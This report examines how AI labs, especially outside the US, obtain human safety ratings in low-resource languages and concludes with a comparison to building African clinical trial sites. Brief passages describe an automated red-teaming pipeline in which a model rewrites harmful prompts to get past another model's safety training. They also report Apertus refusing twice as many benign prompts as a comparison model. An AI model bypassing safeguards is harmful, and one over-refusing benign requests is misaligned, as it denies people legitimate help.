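A language without a benchmark may have plenty of capable speakers, but it probably doesn't have a team that has already written guidelines, trained annotators and learned what goes wrong. If a language has only a few thousand speakers, a lab could struggle even to find enough raters, especially if it also needs a doctor or a lawyer.

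The teams that do exist are often tiny. Creators of African-language datasets often rely on a few volunteers or students working over long periods, according to the introduction to *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026). The paper studies one dataset of 3,565 tweets that three native speakers labelled in seven batches. In a team of three, one person's habits affect a third of the labels, and the lab loses a third of its raters if that person leaves.

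### Measuring agreement

Labs usually measure reliability by having two or more people rate the same answers. Raw agreement, the percentage of answers that get the same label, can be high even when raters disagree about most of the cases that matter. Cohen's kappa helps reveal this problem because it corrects for agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two raters each label two batches of 100 answers as safe or unsafe. Unsafe answers are rare in the first batch and make up half of the second.

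| | Few unsafe answers | Many unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters choose "safe" | 86 | 45 |
| Both choose "unsafe" | 4 | 45 |
| Only the first chooses "unsafe" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second chooses "unsafe" | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 83.6% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.80 |

In the first batch, each rater chooses "safe" 91% of the time and "unsafe" 9% of the time. Two people who labelled at random in those proportions would agree on $0.91^2 + 0.09^2$, or 83.6%, of the answers. Kappa is therefore

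$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.836}{1 - 0.836} \approx 0.39$$

The value is low because the raters agreed on only 4 of the 14 answers that at least one of them marked as unsafe. A lab that saw only the 90% figure would think its safety labels were much more reliable than they are.

But kappa also depends on how common unsafe answers are, so it can fall as a model becomes safer, even if the raters are as careful as before. Comparing kappas between languages is therefore risky unless unsafe answers are about equally common in each.

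Preference labels have a different problem, which is that the two answers are often about equally good. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons in 2022. If guessing would give 50% agreement, these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.46 and 0.26. Both companies still trained much better models with the data, because a reward model can learn from labels only somewhat more accurate than chance if there are enough of them. Labeling errors matter more for rare local harms, because the data may contain just a few examples of each.

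Adding raters doesn't necessarily improve agreement. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), which covers subjective tasks in several languages, including African ones, found that kappa tended to fall as the number of annotators rose. The number of annotators wasn't assigned at random, so this is only a correlation, but a larger group would plausibly contain a wider range of opinions. Three students from one university may agree closely because they have similar backgrounds, and their high kappa would be weak evidence of how other speakers of the language would judge the same answers.

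### When raters disagree about values

Raters sometimes disagree because one of them has plainly made a mistake, such as missing a broken link, misreading the guidelines or clicking the wrong button. In other cases both raters have understood the question and the answer, but they differ about what is offensive or how much risk an adult should be free to take. More training in the guidelines can make them give the same label, but one of them will then be recording the lab's opinion instead of their own.

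There is good evidence that such differences partly follow culture. D3CODE, a 2024 dataset in which more than 4,000 people in 21 countries judged whether sentences were offensive, found substantial differences between regions, which were connected with the raters' moral values. PRISM, another 2024 dataset, collected ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries as they talked with 21 language models. The models ranked differently depending on which region's ratings the researchers counted. Nearly all of the conversations were in English, so language differences can't explain this.

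Predicting the disagreement is harder. *Who and What?* (2026) used D3CODE and a second dataset to study how a text's wording and a rater's traits together affect the label. Offensive, hateful and vulgar words affected labels in both datasets, and some effects of wording depended on the rater. But only one specific effect, that of negative words, appeared in both. The paper warns against applying findings from one set of raters and one task to another. For instance, a lab shouldn't assume that a cultural difference in how American and Indian raters judge insults also holds for medical advice.

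Standard RLHF hides these differences. Suppose that 60% of raters are certain that answer A is better and 40% are just as certain that B is. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a difference in scores of

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

A reward model learns the same difference in score between answers A and B whether 60% of raters firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, or every rater finds the choice close and picks A 60% of the time. So it treats a deep split as a near tie. If the 40% who prefer B all live in one country, training will push the model slightly towards an answer that nearly everyone there rejects.

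Taking a majority vote before training is worse, because it removes the minority's judgments altogether. *Beyond Majority Voting* instead groups annotators by how much they agree with one another and models each group's judgments. A separate model for every annotator would take far more memory, 11 times as much as a single model for Nigerian Pidgin, which had 11 annotators. Many of these models would also have too little data, because some annotators label hardly anything.

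Even when raters are grouped, someone has to decide whether the model should follow the local majority, the lab's own policy or the most cautious group. If the lab has kept each rater's labels, it can at least see that there is a choice to make. It can also repeat some questions a few weeks later. A rater who changes their answer is probably guessing or being careless, while one who gives the same unusual answer again more likely holds a different view or has misunderstood the guidelines. Asking the rater why would usually show which.

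### Why quality control is the bottleneck

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently wanted environments that models couldn't cheat. The main operational difficulty was making more tasks without lowering their quality. One founder told them that finding experts "isn't that hard" compared with managing them and checking their work. A researcher at a newer lab said it was hard to find people to oversee the contractors, keep them motivated and make sure they weren't using language models to do the job.

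When a rater pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its choice, the lab pays for human judgment but gets AI feedback. That feedback misses whatever errors the chatbot misses in Hausa, while the lab believes a native speaker has checked for them. Agreement statistics may not reveal the problem, because raters who use the same chatbot will agree closely with each other.

These interviews concerned difficult technical tasks, and most of the buyers were presumably well funded, since contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. For safety ratings in a low-resource language, finding raters may well be harder than the founder suggests, and checking their work almost certainly is. A manager in California can verify a spreadsheet exercise, but only someone who reads Igala can notice that an Igala rater has been careless. If the lab knows only three people who read Igala well, they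 have to check one another's work.

Having several people judge each answer helps when their mistakes are independent. If each of three raters is right 80% of the time, the majority will be right

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

or about 90% of the time, for three times the cost. The calculation assumes that there is a right answer and that the raters don't share a blind spot. Three urban students who have never heard of a toxic product sold in village markets will all miss it.

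Labs can also look for problems in the timing of labels. In the dataset of 3,565 tweets, the software recorded exactly when each annotator gave each label. The researchers used these records to look for "autopilot", meaning increasingly long runs of the same label as the work goes on. According to the paper's title, the time between the first and last annotator's judgment of the same tweet predicted quality. A small lab could keep such records at almost no cost. But the study had only three annotators, who labeled sentiment, so the result may not carry over to safety ratings.

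A lab can't be sure who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training platforms, including ads with a screenshot of an Outlier dashboard. Somebody in another country can buy an account and work under its owner's name. The buyer may be competent, and the lab would lose little if the task were a maths problem. But a lab paying for a Portuguese person's knowledge of Portugal may get guesses from someone who doesn't know the country.

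### Working conditions

Low effective pay gives people a reason to take such shortcuts. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, interviewed Outlier workers in Portugal, the US, the UK, Argentina and Germany for *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. The workers said their hours in training and meetings were mostly unpaid. Counting all unpaid time, one language worker in Portugal estimated real pay at around $4 an hour, and one in the US estimated it at below $5. These individual estimates may not be typical, but they are plausible. A Telugu rater who earns Outlier's maximum of $7.50 an hour and works one unpaid hour for every two paid ones makes $5 an hour.

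Unpaid training is also bad for the lab. Safety guidelines are long, full of exceptions and likely to change, and a worker who loses money by reading them carefully will tend to skim.

Work is also irregular. A Pulitzer Center reporting project analysed thousands of job posts from Mindrift, a platform owned by the data company Toloka. It concluded that Mindrift recruits large numbers of people despite having limited work for them, to look big enough to win contracts. That fits the arithmetic for Mercor's network. A vendor could also have an honest reason to keep a long list, since a customer may suddenly need 50 tax lawyers, but most people on the list still can't treat the work as a job.

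Better-paid experts face some of the same insecurity. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for specialists such as coders, lawyers and investment bankers, but describes even the most qualified as expendable. Many are between jobs, recent graduates or full-time employees earning extra money in the evenings. Few are likely to stay for years and become senior raters who train others.

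Rating for safety can be distressing too. Outlier's tasks include identifying violent and other sensitive content. Marivate cites Okolo (2024), who found that developers of global AI systems rely on poorly paid workers in regions such as Africa for toxicity filtering and RLHF, and leave them with the psychological burden. In 2022, Anthropic warned its red-teamers about sensitive content and let them switch to other tasks. A lab can easily copy this if it has other work in the same language, but one that hires Igbo speakers only to read abuse has no other tasks to offer them.

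These investigations show that turnover and insecurity are common, but they don't measure the effect on labels. Both probably make labels worse, especially in hard cases, where raters learn from earlier decisions. Marivate also notes that volunteers tire and drop out of long projects, which leaves some languages with less data than others.

A steady team of raters doesn't have to be expensive. Twenty people working five hours a week at $10 an hour would cost $52,000 a year in wages, including paid training time. They would work 5,200 hours, enough for about 50,000 comparisons if they did nothing else. That is several times what a small lab needs in one language, so the team could spend much of its time on local red-teaming and checking the lab's AI judge, or the lab could share the cost with another lab that needs the same raters.

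## How do labs outside the United States get human feedback?

A lab outside the United States can recruit raters at home, buy ratings from a foreign data vendor, or train on judgments that other people's raters or models have already made. China's large labs do all three, while smaller developers elsewhere mostly rely on existing judgments.

### Recruiting raters inside China

Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, pay professionals to show AI systems how they do their jobs. Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) describes how Alibaba's platform Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert recruit professionals including teachers, engineers, architects and writers. A task might be to draft legal advice, assess a company's profitability or assign work to a software agent. Tasks can take hours and pay 100 to 500 yuan, about $14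 to $70 at seven yuan to the dollar. A four-hour task would pay about $3.60 to $18 an hour. The platforms keep broad rights to reuse the work commercially.

On 3 June 2026, China's National Data Administration called for industry experts to be more deeply involved in data annotation, including writing the examples that teach a model how to respond and labelling data for reinforcement learning.

China began building a workforce for simpler labelling earlier. Friday Harbor's *East Data, West Computing, and Descending Labor* (2026), a column from a University of Washington research group, traces how this work has moved from the big technology cities to places such as Guiyang, Taiyuan and Datong. Local governments there have included data services in their development plans, and vocational colleges train students for the work. "AI trainer" became an official term for a new occupation in 2019.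 The column covers selected places and gives no headcount, so it shows that the system exists but not how large it is.

Some of this is clearly safety work. Besides drawing boxes around cars and transcribing speech, the workers rank model answers, test sensitive prompts and review harmful or politically risky content. But in China, content moderation also enforces political rules, and companies are liable for what their systems publish. A Chinese rater may therefore mark an answer "unsafe" because it explains how to make a poison or because it discusses a banned subject. If the lab gives both the same label, a reward model will learn to score both low, and later users of the dataset can't easily separate them.

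A newer group of Chinese start-ups sells expert data. One of them, UniPat, was reportedly negotiating in September 2026 to raise about $300 million, according to 硅星人Pro's article on the boom in such companies, *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). The deal would value UniPat at $2.5 billion before its first anniversary, and Alibaba was said to be leading the investment. A record of a user's actions in an app can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a record of a complete work process for about 10,000. Ten thousand of the cheaper records would cost 10 to 30 million yuan, or roughly $1.4 million to $4.3 million. The same number of ordinary comparisons would cost $13,000 to $50,000 at the rates used earlier for human raters.

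Labs differ in how much data they buy from outside. People in the industry told 硅星人Pro that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had increased their purchases in 2026, and that DeepSeek had created a job dedicated to buying data. MiniMax had only recently begun to set up a purchasing process, and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rarely bought from outside.

Labs also do much of the labelling themselves. One source said that 90% of DeepSeek's researchers work on data. Teams can label while they wait for computing time. This may produce careful labels for mathematics and code, but it is weaker for safety, because a few hundred highly educated engineers in Beijing and Hangzhou know little about how a farmer in Yunnan, let alone a teenager in Lagos, would phrase a question about pesticides.

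### Buying from American vendors

Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, the figure comes from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The estimate is therefore second-hand, although the executives were in a position to know at least their own companies' spending.

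Mercor seems to account for only a small part of the $500 million Forbes estimate. 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026) reports that about 2% of Mercor's revenue came from China in the second quarter of 2026. Based on Mercor's revenue for the first half of the year, that is about $25 million a year, a twentieth of the Forbes estimate. Mercor's chief executive has since put the share at under 1%, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian report on a public quarrel between Mercor and its rivals. Either other vendors sell far more to China than Mercor does, or the $500 million estimate is too high.

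There are many other vendors. On 11 November, the newsletter ChinaTalk published an investigation that linked nine companies to work for Chinese labs, including Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery and Invisible. The evidence and the type of work varied by company. ChinaTalk had data indicating that Mercor sold Alibaba reinforcement learning environments for software engineering. The research firm SemiAnalysis said it believed that Surge had sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these did much to improve Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

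In a test of such material that Mercor published, its specialists prepared 1,928 tasks and used them to train Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an Alibaba model. The share of 480 separate tasks that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. Mercor's guide doesn't identify Alibaba as a customer, and Mercor could have run the experiment on its own because anyone can download Qwen's open models.

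The trade may grow. Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027 to win more customers in the region, including Chinese developers, according to two people who know of the plan, cited in Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Chinese labs can also use vendors outside the United States. Palazzolo's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* is about Appen, an Australian company that Friday Harbor lists among the firms that organise annotation within China.

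None of these reports shows a Chinese lab buying safety labels from an American vendor. The Forbes estimate covers data labelling in general, and the only purchases described in detail are for coding and other professional tasks. Some of the rest may well be red-teaming or harm ratings, but no one has published a figure for those.

### Does China have "almost no data industry"?

Nathan Lambert, who wrote a book on RLHF, visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026 and was struck that there was "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026), a law and doctoral student at Yale, quotes Lambert to support a ban on American sales of training data. Dagher also quotes a co-founder of Z.ai, who complained that China's high-quality data is "fragmented and scattered". He cites the Center for a New American Security, a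 think tank, which found the Chinese data industry so immature that labs resort to collecting the outputs of American models.

China has labelling centres in at least a dozen cities, established vendors such as Datatang and Speechocean, and at least a few well-funded start-ups that sell expert work.

Lambert's account was probably fair in the spring as a comparison with the United States. By one industry count that Dagher cites, four American companies hold more than 75% of the market for specialised training data. Even at its reported valuation, UniPat would be worth an eighth as much as Mercor. A visitor would also have seen Chinese labs doing in-house much of the work that OpenAI or Anthropic would buy. But Lambert visited before the National Data Administration's notice and the reported UniPat deal, and 硅星人Pro estimates that China is only six months to a year behind Silicon Valley in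 this business.

China seems to be short mainly of the skills needed to turn experts' knowledge into data a lab can use, such as writing realistic tasks, setting the criteria for a good answer and catching bad work. A single task can need 40 or 50 scoring criteria. Chinese labs have begun to measure whether purchased data improves their models, and they have blacklisted suppliers whose data was poor. Barber and Denain's interviewees described the same difficulty in America, where vendors have had longer to work on it.

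The shortage matters less for safety feedback in Mandarin, because judging whether an answer is dangerous to a Chinese user rarely requires a simulated office with working software. It requires clear guidelines and people who know China, and China has far more of those people than any American vendor can offer.

### The proposal to stop the sales

Dagher's proposal would extend an existing American rule. In February 2024, President Biden declared it a national security threat for China and other "countries of concern" to acquire Americans' personal data in bulk. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. The Justice Department then wrote the Data Security Program. A company that sells Americans' genomic data to a Chinese buyer, for example, can face civil or criminal penalties under the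 program. The program covers only personal data, so most AI training data falls outside it. Dagher would change this in three steps.

1. The president signs a new order declaring that supplying AI development services to countries of concern is a national security emergency.
2. The Justice Department adds these services to its program. It lists the types of data covered, from experts' written reasoning to reinforcement learning environments, and the Chinese developers covered, and updates both lists over time.
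3. Vendors may not sell to a listed developer at all. Before selling to anyone else, they must find out who owns the customer and what the data will train, and they are liable if they ignore obvious signs.

Datasets and environments open to the general public would stay exempt, partly because an amendment to IEEPA protects "informational materials" and a ban on publishing data could violate the constitutional right to free speech. A rule about custom services is easier to defend in court.

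*Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) reports a narrower demand from Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman who used to chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He argues that a vendor that wants US government contracts should not help any company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies build better AI. Vendors could still work for those companies if they gave up government contracts. Mercor would probably find it easy to give up the Chinese customers instead, since China brings in at most 2% of its revenue.

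Most of Dagher's argument is about whether a ban would work. Data is easy to copy and hard to trace, but he points out that vendors have only a handful of large customers, so checking each one is practical. Under existing law, whistleblowers also receive 10% to 30% of the penalties in such cases, and the industry employs tens of thousands of contractors who might report a violation. He accepts that some data would still get through, as some smuggled chips do, but argues that raising China's costs is worthwhile anyway.

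Theft is a harder problem for the proposed sales ban than smuggling, because the ban does nothing about stolen copies. Mercor suffered a breach in which, according to 硅星人Pro, four terabytes of data leaked. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* treats the breach as a threat to America's lead in specialised data.

It also wouldn't stop labs from learning directly from American models. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models, though analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) think this isn't the only explanation for their progress. If the accusation is right, a lab that can no longer buy expert answers can use these outputs as a cheap substitute, at least for skills that the American models already have.

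Roko's Basilisk, a newsletter that favours a rule, also concedes an objection of principle, which is that the government would have to decide which professional expertise citizens may sell abroad. The newsletter believes no democracy has done this. Dagher's version regulates the vendor, not the individual lawyer or doctor. But if Xpert or Siriser began to recruit Americans directly, the government would have to let those Americans work for a listed developer or extend the ban to individuals.

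Chinese media reject the idea. 观察者网 describes it as an attempt to extend restrictions from chips to data and talent, and Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026) attributes it to American insecurity. Yet China's own commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about restricting transfers of their key training data abroad.

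The strongest practical objection to a ban is that it would give China's data companies a protected market. These companies already have investors, and if Forbes's estimate is right, their largest potential customers would have $500 million a year to spend elsewhere. A ban would therefore probably slow Chinese labs for a year or two in the areas where American vendors are far ahead, but it is much less likely to hold them back for long.

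### What limits on data would do to safety work

Both Dagher and McCaul discuss training data as a source of capability. But the same vendors also sell harm ratings and red-teaming, and Dagher doesn't mention an exception for these services when he describes his rule. A Chinese lab that wanted 500 Americans to look for dangerous answers in its English model would be in the same position as one that wanted 500 bankers to teach its model finance.

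The effect might be small, since nobody has shown that Chinese labs buy much safety work from American vendors. Chinese labs can find Mandarin raters at home, so they would mostly lose feedback in English and on American risks. But American companies use Chinese models, enough that Congress is investigating the practice and the White House has considered banning it. If those models handle American drug slang or suicide hotlines badly, Americans will be among the people harmed.

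A general exception for anything called safety would be too broad, because a record of a successful red-team attack may contain dangerous instructions. ChinaTalk raised a similar concern about environments involving cybersecurity or biology, though it did not establish that the reported sales covered those subjects. A workable exception could let vendors sell judgments of answers written by the Chinese lab's own model on subjects such as self-harm, fraud and abuse, but not weapons or hacking. The lab would learn which answers were bad without receiving new expertise.

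The exemption for public data would help too. Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons from 2022 and Cohere's harmful prompts written by native speakers are open to anyone, and a rule like Dagher's would not change that. An American organisation that wanted Chinese models to be safer could legally publish its safety data. But such comparisons go out of date as a lab's own model changes.

Chinese limits could do similar damage to foreign labs. These labs can hire Mandarin speakers in Taiwan, Singapore or California, but most speakers of Uyghur and Tibetan live in China. The commerce ministry's consultation concerned companies' key training data, which may not include safety labels. A broad final rule would make it very hard for foreign labs to check their models in Uyghur and Tibetan.

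### What Chinese labs disclose about their own training

Technical reports are the best source on whether a lab uses human feedback for safety. Four reports from 2025 describe quite different mixtures of human and AI judgment. The labs have since released newer models and may have changed their methods.

| Model | Who judged the answers | Safety data | Amounts given |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | An earlier DeepSeek model, for helpfulness | Model answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines | 66,000 helpfulness pairs, 106,000 safety prompts |
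| Qwen3 | A reward model trained on human preferences, plus AI judges | No separate set described | None for preference data |
| Kimi K2 | Mainly the model itself, using written criteria | Harmful prompts written by people, then varied by an attacking model | None for preference or safety data |
| GLM-4.5 | Human annotators and AI judges | Safety is one of the things annotators consider | About 5,000 prompts for general reinforcement learning |

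The method used to train GLM-4.5 comes closest to the one OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2022. Annotators compare several answers and weigh safety together with accuracy and how well each answer follows the instructions. When an annotator prefers a helpful but slightly risky answer, the label doesn't record the risk. Anthropic avoided this problem by collecting separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

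Kimi K2's safety training needs the fewest people. Humans write the initial prompts on subjects such as violence, fraud and discrimination. One model then rewrites the prompts to get past a second model's safety training, and a third model judges the results. This fits what 硅星人Pro heard about Moonshot's reluctance to buy outside data.

DeepSeek gives the most specific figures. It reports 106,000 labelled safety prompts, more than twice the number of harmlessness comparisons Anthropic collected in 2022. But it doesn't say who applied the labels, so they could have come from employees, contractors or a model. DeepSeek also tested safety in 50 languages, using largely translated questions, which was more than most developers attempted at the time.

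All four reports omit the raters' languages and nationalities, how often the raters agreed, and how much of the preference data was in languages other than Chinese and English. Readers would need these facts to judge the safety data in any particular language. Qwen3 supports 119 languages and dialects, and Alibaba is very unlikely to have collected human preferences in all of them. American labs are hardly more open about their raters.

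### Smaller developers

Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model, in September 2025. Its developers used almost no new human comparisons. An existing open reward model scored answers to ordinary questions, and an AI judge assessed answers to controversial ones using a human-written "Swiss AI Charter", which draws on national values such as neutrality and consensus. *Constitutional AI* similarly used a model to judge answers against principles written by people.

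In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, Apertus 8B started out safer than Llama 3.1 8B but refused over twice as many benign prompts, so some of its apparent safety probably came from overcaution.

AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, used preference training to make SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, more helpful. Existing reward models scored the answers used in this training. In its published notes for version 3, AI Singapore warned that the models had not been aligned for safety and told users to do their own safety training. That would be difficult for a hospital or school in Jakarta, and guard models made for the region, such as SEALGuard, are a more realistic option.

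In India, Sarvam AI built Sarvam-M in 2025 from a model by the French company Mistral. It trained the model on example answers in English and ten Indian languages, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked automatically, such as mathematics and code. Sarvam's account of the training doesn't mention a stage based on human preferences. Cost is probably not the whole explanation, since Outlier advertises such low pay for Telugu speakers. Training with automatic checks measurably improved the model's results on well-known benchmarks, which harm ratings in Telugu would not have done.

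InkubaLM (2024), a model from the South African company Lelapa AI, has 0.4 billion parameters and covers Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, isiZulu and isiXhosa. Its developers trained it from scratch and prepared instruction data in these languages, but they reported no preference or safety training. With a model that small, the first problem is getting it to produce coherent Hausa, and native raters would have had few good answers to choose between.

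Cohere, based in Canada, is the exception among developers of this kind because it used harmful prompts written by native speakers. Like the others, though, it used models to make most of the comparisons.

Labs that build on someone else's model also inherit its safety training, or the lack of it. AI Singapore based one version of SEA-LION v4 on Alibaba's Qwen3, and AfriqueQwen is also a Qwen variant. A developer who starts from the finished chat version of a Qwen model inherits the preferences of Alibaba's raters, including any political ones, and cannot look up who those raters were or what Alibaba asked them to do.

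## How were clinical trial sites built in countries that had few?

An AI lab can send a model's answers to raters anywhere with an internet connection, but a company testing a malaria vaccine has to go where children catch malaria. Until the mid-2000s, few places in sub-Saharan Africa could run a large trial. *Sustainable development of a GCP-compliant clinical trials platform in Africa* (Ogutu, Baiden and colleagues, 2010) describes the consequences for artemisinin combinations, which became the standard malaria drugs. Most of the trials before approval took place in Asia, and African children took part only in later studies. African health services therefore gave out most new malaria drugs with limited knowledge of how safe and effective they were in the local population.

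### What a trial site needs

A trial site has to recruit patients, treat them according to a fixed plan and keep records that an inspector can check years later. Most African sites began as ordinary health facilities. Ogutu and colleagues found that these facilities lacked suitable rooms for asking patients for consent, giving the study drug and monitoring participants afterwards, and had no system for tracking who was in the trial. A site needs both the rooms and the tracking system to meet Good Clinical Practice (GCP), the international standard for trials.

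A single trial also needs people from many professions. The investigator is the doctor responsible for the trial at a site. Coordinators run it from day to day, laboratory technologists test the samples, data managers and statisticians handle the results, and monitors compare the trial's records with the patients' files.

An ethics committee has to decide whether a trial's risks are acceptable and whether participants will understand what they are agreeing to. In most countries a drug regulator must approve the trial too. Weak oversight can delay research as much as a missing laboratory can. The European & Developing Countries Clinical Trials Partnership (EDCTP), which funds trials and training in Africa, gives the example of Liberia during the Ebola epidemic of 2014–16. Researchers launched three large trials of vaccines and treatments, but Liberia's regulator, created only in 2010, was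 not ready to review and oversee them. This contributed to a slow start, and the trials began only when the outbreak was nearly over.

A site also depends on families who agree to take part and keep coming back for years. *Health Providers' Perceptions of Clinical Trials* shows that ordinary clinics in three African countries do much of the work of recruiting these families and keeping them in the trial. The research centre at Kintampo, in Ghana, enrolled 1,333 children in a malaria vaccine trial. Three public health centres, 19 to 51 km away, recruited, vaccinated and monitored children, and treated them both during and outside working hours.

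### The Malaria Clinical Trials Alliance

Foreign sponsors used to hire contract research organisations (CROs), companies that run trials for a fee, to provide the expertise that African sites lacked. According to Ogutu and colleagues, CROs put African scientists under intense pressure to meet Good Clinical Practice (GCP) standards, then left once they had recruited enough patients. The staff they had trained had to find other jobs.

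The Malaria Clinical Trials Alliance (MCTA), a programme of the INDEPTH Network, aimed to prepare enough sites for upcoming malaria trials and to help those sites become self-sustaining. The network's *MCTA* describes the second aim as keeping sites functional after a trial ends. INDEPTH is a group of research centres in developing countries that track the population of a defined area. The Gates Foundation's *INDEPTH Network* (2006) records a grant of $17,045,956 over 61 months from February 2006.

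The alliance chose 16 sites in 10 countries, from Senegal to Mozambique. All of them already worked with one of two organisations that develop malaria drugs and vaccines. The alliance's visiting teams found that even sites thought to be well established had gaps that needed urgent work. The alliance spent about $7.2 million on buildings and equipment in the first three years.

| Spending on sites, 2006–2008 | Amount | Share |
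|---|---|---|
| Refurbishing clinics | $2.00 million | 28% |
| Laboratory equipment | $1.90 million | 27% |
| 11 digital X-ray machines | $1.24 million | 17% |
| Offices and office equipment | $1.15 million | 16% |
| Refurbishing laboratories | $0.68 million | 10% |
| Equipment for patient care | $0.19 million | 3% |

Thirteen sites applied for this money, which comes to roughly $550,000 each. An earlier study had recommended $2 million to bring one site up to GCP standards. MCTA's figure is lower partly because the sites already existed and trial sponsors covered other costs.

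Equipment was hard to deliver and harder to maintain. Some countries charged customs duty of up to 50%. The X-ray machines, which MCTA bought centrally and shipped from the Netherlands, took several months to reach some sites. Where no local dealer could service the machines, technicians had to come from another country, and immigration procedures delayed some of them for months. MCTA had the sites buy everything else through distributors in their own country or a nearby one, even though prices varied.

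GCP workshops drew 169 attendances over three years according to the annual figures, though the paper gives a total of 189. MCTA also helped 18 people become professionally certified as coordinators, auditors, investigators or GCP trainers, and supported the region's first examination centre for these qualifications, in Nairobi. Sites also taught one another. Kombewa, in Kenya, was especially good at finding malaria parasites under a microscope, so the centre of excellence there helped the other sites exchange blood slides every quarter to check their technicians' work.

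Sites that were preparing for vaccine trials improved more, on average, than those that worked only on drugs. Three of the drug-only sites got no building money because they had no trial under way or planned. Ogutu and colleagues conclude that capacity is best built in preparation for a specific trial, since otherwise equipment stands idle. This is plausible, but the vaccine sites also received investment from the vaccine's developers, and MCTA gave more help to sites with upcoming trials, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preparing for a trial. Nearly everyone who wrote the paper was also on MCTA's staff.

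### RTS,S puts the sites to work

Most of these sites were preparing for a trial of RTS,S, a malaria vaccine developed by GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). This phase III trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval, ran from March 2009 to January 2014 at 11 sites in seven countries, all supported by MCTA. According to *Safety and immunogenicity of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine in infants and children*, an ethics board at every site and a regulator in every country approved the plan.

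Bagamoyo, in Tanzania, was one of the 11 sites. *Experience and challenges from clinical trials with malaria vaccines in Africa* reports that it got a new research laboratory, a renovated children's ward and better telecommunications, and set up its own team to check the quality of its work. Other sites started with less. *Development of standardized laboratory methods and quality processes* (Swysen, Bruls and colleagues, 2011) reports that some lacked an adequate power supply and many had to set up microbiology from scratch. Every site received two of each major machine so that testing could continue if one broke down.

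The trial's result depended on people counting parasites in blood by eye. Two microscopists read every slide independently. If one found parasites and the other didn't, a third read it and the majority decided. A third also read the slide if both counts were above 400 parasites per microlitre and one was more than twice the other, with a looser rule for lower counts. If the first two readers counted 1,000 and 1,800, the recorded result would be their geometric mean (the square root of their product), about 1,342. If they counted 1,000 and 3,000, a third would read the slide. If the third counted 2,500, the recorded result would be the geometric mean of the two closest counts, 2,500 and 3,000, which is about 2,739.

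The trial also tested the microscopists. Each was due to receive 20 slides from a South African reference laboratory three times a year. These would include slides with no parasites, slides with other parasite species, and repeats to check consistency.

| Grade | Correct species | Counts within 25% of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90% | 50% |
| Reference | 80% | 40% |
| Competent | 70% | 30% |
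| In training | below 70% | below 30% |

Anyone in the bottom grade had to stop reading trial slides for four months, until they had retrained and passed. The thresholds for counting seem low because the task is difficult. Even the "true" value was the median of counts by several laboratories, including those at the trial sites.

The sites enrolled 15,459 infants and young children, about 1,400 per site. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Final trial results of the world's most advanced malaria vaccine* reports that three doses and a booster reduced malaria episodes by 36% over four years in the older group, who were 5 to 17 months old at the first dose. The sites also detected a rare possible harm, meningitis, which occurred in 21 of the older children in the two vaccine groups and one in the control group.

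Later experience has mostly been reassuring. Gavi's *Major study confirms impact of the malaria vaccine* describes an evaluation of routine use in which hospital admissions for severe malaria fell by 22%, with no sign of excess meningitis. Twenty-five African countries now include a malaria vaccine in their childhood immunisation programmes.

### What was left when the money ended

MCTA's grant ran out in 2011. By then, according to the INDEPTH Network's *Malaria Clinical Trials Alliance (MCTA)*, ten sites had new or improved clinics and laboratories, 11 had buildings to store trial records for years, and at least 12 had written strategic plans. That account describes a second phase only as a hope. The Gates Foundation's *INDEPTH Network* (2008) reports another $28.6 million for the network, but this was for a ten-year programme on how well malaria drugs work after approval.

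Sites still had to maintain equipment and pay staff after a trial ended. While the RTS,S trial was running, Swysen and colleagues warned that its sites would later face expensive supplies and maintenance contracts. In *MALVAC 2012 scientific forum*, a report on a World Health Organization meeting, Vannice, Brown and colleagues (2012) write that MCTA had helped create 15 working sites, but that maintenance costs, site ownership and keeping staff were still unsolved problems.

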